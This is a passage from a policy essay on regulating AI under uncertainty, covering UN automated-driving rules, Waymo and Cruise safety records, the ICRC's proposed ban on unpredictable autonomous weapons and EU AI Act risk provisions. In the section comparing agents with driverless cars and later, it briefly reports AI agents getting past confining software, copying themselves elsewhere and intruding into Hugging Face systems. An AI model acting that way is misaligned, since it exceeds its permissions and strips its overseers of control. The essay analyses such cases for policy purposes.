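- Vehicle: only passenger cars.
- Driver: someone has to be ready to take over. If the driver does not respond to a request within about ten seconds, the car starts to bring itself to a stop.

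Because of these limits, the manufacturer did not have to show that the system would notice a child stepping out from behind a parked van, since the system could not operate on streets where that happens. The speed limit also made crashes less severe, since a car at 130 km/h has almost five times as much kinetic energy as at 60 km/h.

Countries soon relaxed most of the limits. They extended the regulation to trucks, buses and coaches in November 2021, and in June 2022 they voted to raise the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allow automatic lane changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents on vehicle rules, the 2022 amendments also added requirements on responding to emergency vehicles and collecting data.

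Experience on the road can have played only a small part in this expansion. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that Germany proposed the higher speed in September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect. Mercedes-Benz, the first manufacturer to get an approval under it, began selling its system in Germany in May 2022, a month before the vote. The restriction to passenger cars also had little to do with evidence. Negotiators had agreed to it to meet a deadline, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the industry later reviewed whether the same requirements would suit other vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) shows that experts were still working on the test provisions and the rules for lane changes above 60 km/h in the last weeks before the 2022 vote.

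The countries therefore widened the regulation mainly because they had agreed on the requirements a faster system would have to meet. Such an agreement is weaker evidence of safety than a long record of safe driving, but the regulation only limits what an authority may approve. Each manufacturer still has to show that its own system meets the requirements. Mercedes-Benz started at 60 km/h and got German approval for 95 km/h only in December 2024, when the regulation already allowed 130 km/h.

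Since 2022 the European Union has allowed fully automated vehicles for certain uses, but only up to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, according to the draft law in Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026). This cap limits the total harm even if nobody knows how often each vehicle will crash. The draft lifts the cap first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, because the technology is ready for mass production and the existing rules on steering and braking now fit it. These cars move very slowly and stay in parking areas. The final version adds technical requirements specific to valet parking, which authorities must check before approval.

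### The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted for rules on vehicles that do all the driving themselves. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum adopted identical requirements under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. Each of its members decides whether to put the rules into national law, and *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says it is almost certain that the United States will not.

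As of October 2026, the version under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of the 62 parties object, which means at least 13. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

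The new rules require a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the draft that Sidley describes, the manufacturer has to:

1. Define the operating limits, including the area, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic.
2. Identify the hazards within those limits and explain how the design reduces them.
3. Provide evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads, and show that the simulations are realistic enough to rely on.
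4. Argue that the residual risk is not unreasonable.

The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, and must monitor its vehicles in use, learn from any safety problems and report them to the authorities. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would make manufacturers investigate the cause of any collision during testing. If the automated system contributed, they would have to show before approval that they had dealt with the cause.

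The rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but do not set a maximum crash rate. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to make that comparison as long as they explain it. If they use average crash statistics, which include drunk and exhausted drivers, a system could beat the average and still be less safe than a careful driver. Comparing the system with a model of an attentive driver's reactions is a harder test, but the result depends on how realistic the model is.

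As in the Kalkar reactor case, this flexible standard leaves officials to decide what is safe enough. They must decide before driverless cars have driven far enough for anyone to measure how often they kill people.

### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse than human drivers. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Less severe harm is more frequent, so it takes much less driving to bound:

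| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

Accumulating enough miles is less of an obstacle now than it was in 2016. According to The Korea Herald, private companies in China and the United States had about 8,000 robotaxis (driverless taxis) in 2025. If each drove only 100 miles a day, together they would cover 275 million miles in less than a year. But that total would combine different companies, software versions and cities, so the overall result could look good even if one system were dangerous.

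Waymo, the largest American operator, has published data on 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. Even with no deaths, that distance would only show that the death rate is below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human average. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. If a regulator counts one death against a system, the distance needed to show that its death rate is no higher than the human average rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. If the regulator counts only deaths that the system caused, it has to decide who was to blame, and with so few deaths a single decision can change the result.

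The evidence on injuries is much better. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in such results, but American operators must report crashes to the federal regulator, so outsiders can at least check the number of crashes. The human crash figures are less certain because people do not report every minor crash, and the researchers had to estimate how many were missing.

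For Waymo's cars in those cities, the rate of injury crashes is therefore well below the human level. The cars probably also kill fewer people, since similar crashes cause both serious injuries and deaths, but the deaths alone are too few to prove it. The record also covers only the conditions in which Waymo collected it, so some of the evidence stops applying each time a regulator widens the operating limits. In November 2025 the company began offering motorway trips to the public, and millions of miles on city streets provide little evidence about crashes at motorway speed.

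Mileage is also weak evidence about failures that affect many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some Waymo cars stopped in the street and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service. A faulty software update or a cyberattack could make a whole fleet fail on the same day, even if every car had driven safely until then. A safety case has to address such failures through the design, for example by installing each update on a few cars first.

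### How Cruise lost its permits

California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, for testing them without one and for offering them to the public. In August 2023 the state allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated, and Cruise agreed.

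On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the department suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. The company could still test with a safety driver.

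The department did not know how often Cruise's cars would make this mistake, and it could not work that out from one crash. For more than a week it did not know about the dragging. Cruise had shown officials a video the day after the crash, but they said it ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The company hired lawyers to investigate, and they later found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging.

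The department said it suspended Cruise mainly because the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. It did not have to prove that the cars crashed more often than human drivers, and Cruise had claimed that they crashed less often. The suspension had no end date, so Cruise would have had to satisfy the department before its cars could return. This was in effect a moratorium on one company, while Waymo kept its permits.

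Reducing the fleet, a milder measure the department had already used in August, would have reduced the number of accidents but would not have helped officials find out whether Cruise was telling them everything. Operators collect almost all the evidence about their own cars, so if a regulator cannot trust a company's account of one crash, it also has reason to doubt the crash counts and test results on which the permits depend.

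Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software reacts after a collision. It had not resumed driverless rides in California by December 2024, when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

### What an AI agent shares with a driverless car

California could permit driverless cars before anyone had established an upper limit on their death rate because their mistakes did limited harm and were easy to notice. A crash happens in one place, usually has witnesses and rarely harms more than a few people. An AI agent's mistakes can also be easy to count when its task is narrow. If an agent issues refunds for a shop, each wrong payment appears in the accounts. But an agent with open access to the internet can harm people its operator has never heard of, and the operator may notice only afterwards, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face intrusion.

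Cruise's suspension took effect quickly because the company knew where its cars were and could park them. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can likewise switch it off, unless the agent has copied itself elsewhere. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot switch off the copies that other people run.

Operating limits are also more reliable for cars than for AI agents. A robotaxi's software confines it to part of a city, and if that software failed, the car would still have to travel by road, where people could see it. Its designers also give it no goal that leaving the area would help it reach. An AI agent may find that a forbidden tool or website would help it reach its goal, and a capable agent may get past the software that confines it, as OpenAI's agents did.

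Regulators can compare driverless cars with human drivers because governments have counted road deaths for decades and know roughly how far people drive. Some of the work of AI agents has a similar baseline. For example, a shop can measure how often its staff issue wrong refunds. But nobody has comparable figures for an assistant that might write a contract and then reconfigure a server. The unit of measurement is also unclear, since a thousand actions could be harmless searches or changes to a hospital's records.

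A general-purpose agent could still earn permission for one task at a time, as a robotaxi does for one city at a time. The shop might let its agent issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, compare the agent's errors with the staff's for a few months, and then raise the limit to $200. The shop would have to restrict the agent's tools to refunds throughout the trial. If it then wanted the agent to manage its payment servers, the refund record would be almost useless as evidence, and the agent would have to start again with a person approving each command.

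## The proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons

Weapons that choose their own targets are harder for regulators to judge than driverless cars, whose crashes leave records. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information does not always show how involved a person was in a particular attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war, wants states to ban such weapons if nobody can predict well enough what they will do. This proposal comes close to banning AI systems for uncertainty itself, because a weapon could be banned before it had harmed any civilians.

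The ICRC sets out its reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper it first published in October 2025. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after a person activates it. The weapon's sensors react to anything that fits a general profile, such as the shape and heat of a type of tank, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Such weapons need not contain AI. Examples include landmines, which are crude, and the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles.

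The ICRC proposes a treaty with two prohibitions. One covers weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The other covers weapons that armies design or use to attack people directly. All other autonomous weapons would stay lawful within limits:

- Targets: only certain types, preferably objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars.
- Area, duration and scale: a confined zone, a short time and a small operation.
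- Situation: no civilians or civilian objects present.
- Supervision: a person can intervene and switch the weapon off in time, or, where necessary, it destroys or disables itself.

The proposed ban would apply to any weapon that remained unpredictable, whatever its safeguards. A developer could avoid the ban by making the weapon predictable, for example by freezing its software before each mission.

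### Opaque weapons, learning weapons and swarms

The ICRC starts from customary law, which already forbids every state from using weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Nobody can aim such weapons at a specific military target or limit their effects as the law requires. Firing a cannon into a crowd is an unlawful attack, but it doesn't make the cannon an unlawful weapon. The ICRC argues that a weapon is lawful only if an army can use it lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use.

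An opaque weapon may fail this requirement. If commanders cannot understand, predict or explain what its software will select, they cannot direct it at a particular target. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind. A weapon that learns during an attack is worse, because its behaviour may change after a person has activated it, in which case earlier tests would no longer apply.

In a swarm, many drones react to one another, and the group may behave in ways that nobody programmed into any single drone. Commanders would at best know how likely each outcome was. The ICRC doubts that this would be enough for them to direct a swarm or limit its effects, and concludes that complex swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

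The argument for a ban is strongest for weapons that learn during an attack, since no earlier test can cover behaviour they have not yet learned. Opacity alone is a weaker reason for a ban. A neural network that recognises warships might be impossible to explain and still identify the right ships in thousands of varied tests, so a military could predict its effects without understanding how it works. Courts had a further reason to object to opaque software in policing and welfare, because people must be able to challenge its results, but that reason does not carry over to missile strikes, which their targets cannot appeal.

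The ICRC's wording leaves it unclear whether the ban would cover such a network. In a summary it later added to the paper, the ICRC proposes to ban weapons that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain. Read literally, this would prohibit the warship detector however reliable it was.

### Why commanders must assess every possible strike

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. It also forbids disproportionate attacks, meaning those in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. When courts review a ban, they use a different proportionality test and ask whether the state restricts people's rights more than its aim justifies. A drone strike on an ammunition store beside a house could be proportionate under the law of war, and a treaty banning that type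 of drone could still pass the courts' test.

People have to make these judgements, because the law places that duty on whoever plans or decides on an attack. With an ordinary missile, an officer can assess a particular target just before firing. An autonomous weapon strikes after the last human decision, so the officer has to make the assessment before activating it, without knowing which target it will hit. The ICRC therefore argues that the officer must be sure that any strike the weapon might make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it happens while the weapon is active. That means allowing for foreseeable changes, such as civilians returning to a village.

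The argument depends partly on when an attack begins, which is disputed. The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and strikes a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. A protocol on mines supports this view, because several of its rules apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine, before anyone steps on it. If the whole operation counted as one attack, an army might weigh the total civilian harm from a hundred strikes against their combined military advantage, and so justify a strike that would be unlawful on its own.

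No officer can assess an unlimited number of possible strikes, so the operating limits have to reduce the number. If a weapon searches for tanks in one square kilometre of empty desert for ten minutes, the officer can check the area beforehand, and little is likely to change. If it searches 100 square kilometres around a town for ten hours, the area multiplied by the time is 6,000 times as large. During those hours, a school bus may stop beside a tank, or a tank crew may surrender.

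Limits on targets help in a similar way. A warship is a military object whatever it is doing, but a school becomes a lawful target only under specific conditions, such as when soldiers use it as a base. A sensor that recognises school buildings cannot detect whether those conditions are met. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier who is a lawful target now may be wounded or surrendering a few seconds later. This is one reason the ICRC wants a separate ban on weapons that target people.

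Many armies already observe such limits. According to the ICRC, they use most autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. Even a weapon that constantly makes mistakes cannot kill civilians in an area where there are none, but the army must be right about who is there and the weapon must not leave the area. War also makes these weapons less reliable than in peacetime, because the enemy may hack the software or deceive the sensors.

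### What the negotiating texts prohibit

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement.

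The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war). The phrase "as required by IHL" ties the ban to existing law. A weapon is prohibited only if it is less predictable than the law already requires, and states disagree about how much predictability that is. The draft also prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that, for some other reason, nobody could use lawfully.

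The draft includes many of the ICRC's operating limits, but mostly as things that states "should" do, such as limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described prohibitions related to existing law and a requirement for human judgement and control. He mentioned the need to understand a weapon's effects only as a basis for measures to reduce risk. By his account, unpredictability is still not a separate ground for a ban.

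| Question | ICRC proposal | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026, as participants described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is unpredictability a ground for prohibition? | Yes, in its own right | Only if the effects are less predictable than existing law requires | Prohibitions relate to existing law, and understanding the effects is a basis for reducing risk |
| May a weapon change its own mission? | Learning during an attack may make it indiscriminate by nature | States should prevent significant changes without human intervention | France said that experts still had to work on limits to such changes |
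| What legal force does the text have? | A binding treaty | None, and its future status is open | None, and its future status is open |

Judging from the debate, neither text includes the separate ban on targeting people. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended including that ban in any future binding treaty.

Several states thought the September report was too weak. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, the United States and Russia removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Others wanted to make sure the report did not commit them to anything new. Just before the report's adoption, Türkiye said that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards, according to a United Nations transcript.

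In the same transcript, the chair explained that whether the report covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If soldiers send a weapon to find any tanks in an area, it counts as autonomous because it selects which ones to attack. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a specific group that the soldiers have selected themselves, such as a particular enemy formation.

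### The November 2026 Review Conference

The parties to the convention had to decide in November whether to turn these elements into a treaty. Most wanted to start negotiations. In October, 163 states had backed a United Nations resolution calling for an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

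In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the conference. He writes for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty. A majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to be finished by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

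The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity to start negotiating one.

Russia led the resistance to a binding treaty. The United States also avoided committing to one, but diplomats told The Guardian that its delegation had sought a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Antena 3 also reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement. The position of France and Germany is less clear than this suggests, because in October both had joined a group of 50 states that called for a negotiating mandate,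 according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which also relies on The Guardian.

Under the consensus rule, supporters of a ban must persuade every party, including those that develop the weapons. If they fail, the weapons stay lawful unless existing law forbids them. The ICRC's proposal would reverse this burden of proof, because an army that could not predict a weapon's effects would not be allowed to use it. States could agree on such a rule outside the convention, as they did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

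### Objections to the ban

Russia argued at the September meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that nobody had given a convincing reason for more preventive restrictions. It wants each state to decide how people should control these weapons. The ICRC agrees that existing law applies and argues that it already prohibits some unpredictable weapons, so a new treaty may seem unnecessary.

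One reply is that states interpret the existing rules differently, for example on when an attack begins. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law. States have also added specific bans to general rules. They tried restrictions and precautions for anti-personnel mines before agreeing on a full ban, and they prohibited blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. These differences in interpretation are a good reason to clarify the law, but they weaken any claim that a treaty would only restate it. A state that reads the existing rules more loosely would be accepting a new restriction, and it can reasonably ask for evidence that the restriction is necessary.

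Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Soldiers misidentify targets too, and they may shoot because they are frightened or angry. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. But to know whether it would, an army needs evidence of how the weapon behaves in the conditions where it will operate. Without that evidence, the claimed benefit is a guess. An army that has it may be able to predict the weapon's effects well enough that the ban would not cover the weapon.

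The argument is stronger against the ban on targeting people, which would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The ICRC replies that no general profile can capture all the ways people move and behave in war, so a weapon could not reliably recognise someone who is surrendering. Better test results could answer that objection, but not the ICRC's further objection to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines at all.

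A more technical difficulty is that predictability is a matter of degree. The ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. But artillery shells scatter, and nobody knows exactly where each will land. The proposed ban allows for this with the word "sufficiently" but sets no threshold, so a government could declare its own weapon predictable enough. Under the December draft, states would review their own weapons, and sharing their review practices would be voluntary.

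Other laws also work without a numerical threshold, including the German law on nuclear reactors. The comparison with artillery is also limited, because gunners know from test firings how widely shells scatter and choose where to aim, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon also has to predict what it will attack. Even so, predictability depends on where an army uses the weapon. A swarm might be dangerously unpredictable over a city, but over open sea with no civilian ships nearby, an army could put an upper limit on the harm to civilians without knowing what each drone would do. The December draft allows for this by referring to the circumstances of use, unlike the ICRC's view that some swarms are indiscriminate by nature.

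Finally, a country that obeys a ban may face an enemy that ignores it. Creutz observes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026) that states seem to care most about military advantage and great-power status. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because a pilot-controlled drone can look exactly like one that chooses its own targets, and a software update might turn the first into the second.

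Supporters of a ban can answer that armies would give up less under it than under a ban on all autonomous weapons, because a weapon that its own commander cannot predict may also hit the commander's troops. Inspectors or witnesses could also check some of the operating limits, such as whether a weapon is fixed in place, without seeing its software. The UN human rights office also warned before the conference that unless states prohibited weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals might increasingly get hold of them.

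These answers reduce the problem of cheating but do not remove it, since a country losing a war may use a weapon whose behavior it cannot predict. The European Court of Justice rejected a similar argument, that the hormone ban would create a black market, and upheld the ban. But farmers who obeyed that ban risked only their income, while a country that obeys a weapons ban when others do not could lose a war.

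## How the EU AI Act treats uncertainty

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a general law on AI that does not cover military systems, prohibits certain practices and sets stricter duties for systems that pose more risk. It does not ban any system for being unpredictable, whereas the ICRC wants to ban certain weapons for that reason. The Act's approach works when people know what a system is for and roughly what can go wrong, but an agent whose behaviour nobody can predict has no obvious place in it.

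### Bans that depend on purpose

Article 5 of the Act lists the prohibited practices. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, summarises most of them:

- manipulating people with techniques they do not notice, in ways that cause harm
- exploiting the weaknesses of vulnerable groups
- social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour
- certain kinds of predictive policing
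- collecting facial images indiscriminately for recognition databases
- recognising emotions in sensitive settings, such as workplaces
- identifying people in public by their faces in real time for the police, with narrow exceptions

Other systems fall into three lower categories. High-risk systems are legal if the provider, usually the company that develops them, meets detailed requirements. Some systems only have to be open about being AI, and most have no special duties. The same agent can move between these categories when its task changes:

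| What a company sells the agent for | Category |
|---|---|
| Writing dialogue for video games | No special duties |
| Chatting with customers | Must disclose that it is a machine |
| Sorting job applications | High-risk |
| Reading office workers' emotions from their faces | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions |
| Doing general office work for days with open internet access | Usually not high-risk |

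The Act classifies the agent in the last row by its intended purpose, which the provider sets in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The agent may be the least predictable of the five, but that does not put it in a higher category. A company that sells an agent for office work does not have to treat it as high-risk just because nobody knows what else it might do.

The possible damage does matter for safety components, such as software that controls part of a medical device. A component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, or if it performs a safety function. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the second condition to components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.

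### A ban that safeguards can avoid

The 2026 amendment also added two prohibitions. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Providers may still develop the technical ability to make such images, but they may not sell a system in either of two cases:

1. The provider intends the system to generate the prohibited material.
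2. The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

The first case is an outright ban. In the second, the provider can sell the system once its safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. As in the Kalkar reactor case, it is therefore not enough for a provider to do as well as everyone else.

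The second case comes closer than anything else in Article 5 to banning a system because its provider cannot control it, but it still requires someone to know which harmful result to expect. Legislators already knew the harm from "nudification" apps, which had spread widely before they acted. They could write a similar rule for agents that break into other people's computers, because the Hugging Face intrusion made that result foreseeable and tests might show whether it is reproducible. Such a rule would not cover an agent whose possible harms nobody has identified.

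The legislators also explained why they considered the new bans proportionate. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented to them. Providers of systems with other purposes need only reasonable and adequate safeguards. Tailoring a ban this closely would be much harder if nobody could describe the harm.

### Risk without a probability

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition does not specify how to combine the two, but the usual method is to multiply them.

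Suppose an AI agent maintains a hospital's computers, and one serious mistake would destroy 100,000 patient records. If the chance of that mistake is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is 100 records a year. But if all anyone can say is that the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 million, the expected loss could be anywhere from 10,000 records a year to one record every hundred years.

A cautious regulator would use the upper end of this range, as the rule for proportional oversight requires. Another might take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, ten records a year, though no evidence favours that figure. A third might assume there is no relevant risk until someone demonstrates one. The definition allows all three approaches, so it does not determine whether missing evidence counts for or against the agent.

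Harm to people's rights is hard to quantify even when its probability is known. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that the word "risk" implies a calculation, but the Act also applies it to fundamental rights, which require qualitative judgement. A company can count how many job applicants its software rejects, but no formula converts an unfair rejection into an equivalent loss of privacy.

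Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, criticised a draft of the Act for lacking a clear method of assessing risk in specific situations. They propose a method from climate research that builds a scenario from the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability and the responses of others. They then use Alexy's weight formula to check whether the resulting restrictions are proportionate.

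Scenarios help even if the agent remains unpredictable. The hospital knows how many records the agent can reach and whether there is a copy the agent can't reach. An offline backup would greatly reduce the damage from a mistake, whatever the chance of one. But the hospital can't use scenarios to work out that chance.

### How much residual risk is acceptable

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them, and take measures against them until they can judge the residual risk acceptable. They must also study data from actual use, which may reveal other risks.

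The Act therefore covers unforeseen risks, but mainly after the system is in use. The range of risks that count as "reasonably foreseeable" can also grow over time. Before July 2026, a provider might have argued that it could not have expected an agent to leave its test environment and attack another company, but that argument is much weaker now.

Article 9 does not define "acceptable". Providers have to test against probabilistic thresholds set beforehand, but they choose the figures. By the 3/n bound, a provider that tolerates a 1% failure rate needs about 300 runs without a failure. The threshold has to suit the system's intended purpose, so an agent meant to summarise medical files would satisfy it with 300 good summaries. Those summaries would not show what the agent might do to the hospital's network. In most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, no outside body has to check the provider's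 assessment before the system is sold.

While the Act was still a draft, the European Commission wanted providers to reduce risk "as far as possible", a phrase from medical device law. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, argue that this standard is unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard. When the Commission insisted that makers of medical devices ignore costs, the bodies that certify the devices no longer knew how much risk reduction was enough. Some consultants advised companies to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

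Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a standard of reasonableness, as in negligence law, which compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents. The European Parliament had proposed several changes of this kind. The final text adopts some of Parliament's language, requiring providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible". But it omits the proposal to weigh safeguards against a system's benefits, and it requires the residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable" rather than "reasonably judged" to be so.

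A reasonableness standard makes the provider's choice easier to inspect, but it is hard to apply under uncertainty. To decide whether another month of testing is worth the cost, a provider needs some idea of what the tests might find, and it may have none for a new kind of agent. The standard of maximum reduction doesn't require that estimate, but it would keep the provider testing forever.

Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, a limit that comes from a change the member states proposed. Read literally, this excludes a danger that nobody knows how to reduce. That is the reverse of the Kalkar ruling, which requires an authority to refuse a licence if a necessary precaution does not yet exist.

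Teichmann reads the Act more strictly, concluding that a provider should not deploy a system if even state-of-the-art measures cannot make its residual risk acceptable. This reading better fits the Act's aim of protecting health and safety, and Article 9 also requires the *overall* residual risk to be acceptable. But it is an interpretation, and a provider could dispute it by citing the Act's limit on which risks count.

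### Oversight in proportion to autonomy

The European Commission's *Article 14* is the part of the Act closest to proportional oversight. It requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing it must be able to notice unexpected behaviour, override the system's output and stop the system in a safe state.

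Uncertainty is not on this list. Suppose two agents do the same work in the same hospital with the same autonomy, but one has run safely for years and the other is new. If the hospital measures risk by the upper bound on harm, the new agent needs closer oversight. If it counts only demonstrated harm, it can supervise both the same way.

Article 14 also requires supervision to match the agent's autonomy. It limits that autonomy only indirectly, by requiring the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. An agent that works too fast for anyone to follow, or that can copy itself to machines beyond its owner's control, might fail this requirement. The provider would then have to restrict the agent or keep it off the market.

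The Act requires people overseeing an AI system to remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much, because their presence alone is not enough. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

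### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Articles 9 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems, so they usually don't cover a general office agent. But the Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as the language models that agents run on. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from those models' advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

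In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that systemic risk is mainly a stand-in for not knowing what these models will do. In finance, where the term is well established, people can study past crises such as the one in 2008, whereas the systemic risks of AI are still largely speculative. Carey also objects that the law treats systemic risk as either present or absent, and leaves providers to decide much of what the term covers.

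The computing power used to train a model does not measure how dangerous it is, but a regulator can check it before knowing how the model behaves. A provider whose model exceeds the Act's compute threshold can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, so missing evidence counts against it. Exceeding the threshold leads to more testing and reporting but does not restrict what the model may do.

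Carey's third criticism is that a model may have systemic risk while an agent that runs on it falls into no high-risk category. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This lets one authority examine an agent together with its model, but it does not make the agent high-risk.

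If a model seems dangerous, the Commission can intervene. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to request that a provider do the following:

- comply with its duties under the Act
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

A provider that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The provider may also offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding.

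The Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern to request that a provider reduce a model's risk. Recalling a model is more drastic, but only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still demand solid evidence for a recall, because the EU courts require more than conjecture for any precautionary restriction. The Commission would then have the burden of proof.

### The code of practice

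The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, puts more of the burden on providers. Independent experts drafted it, and companies can sign it to show how they meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and covers dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

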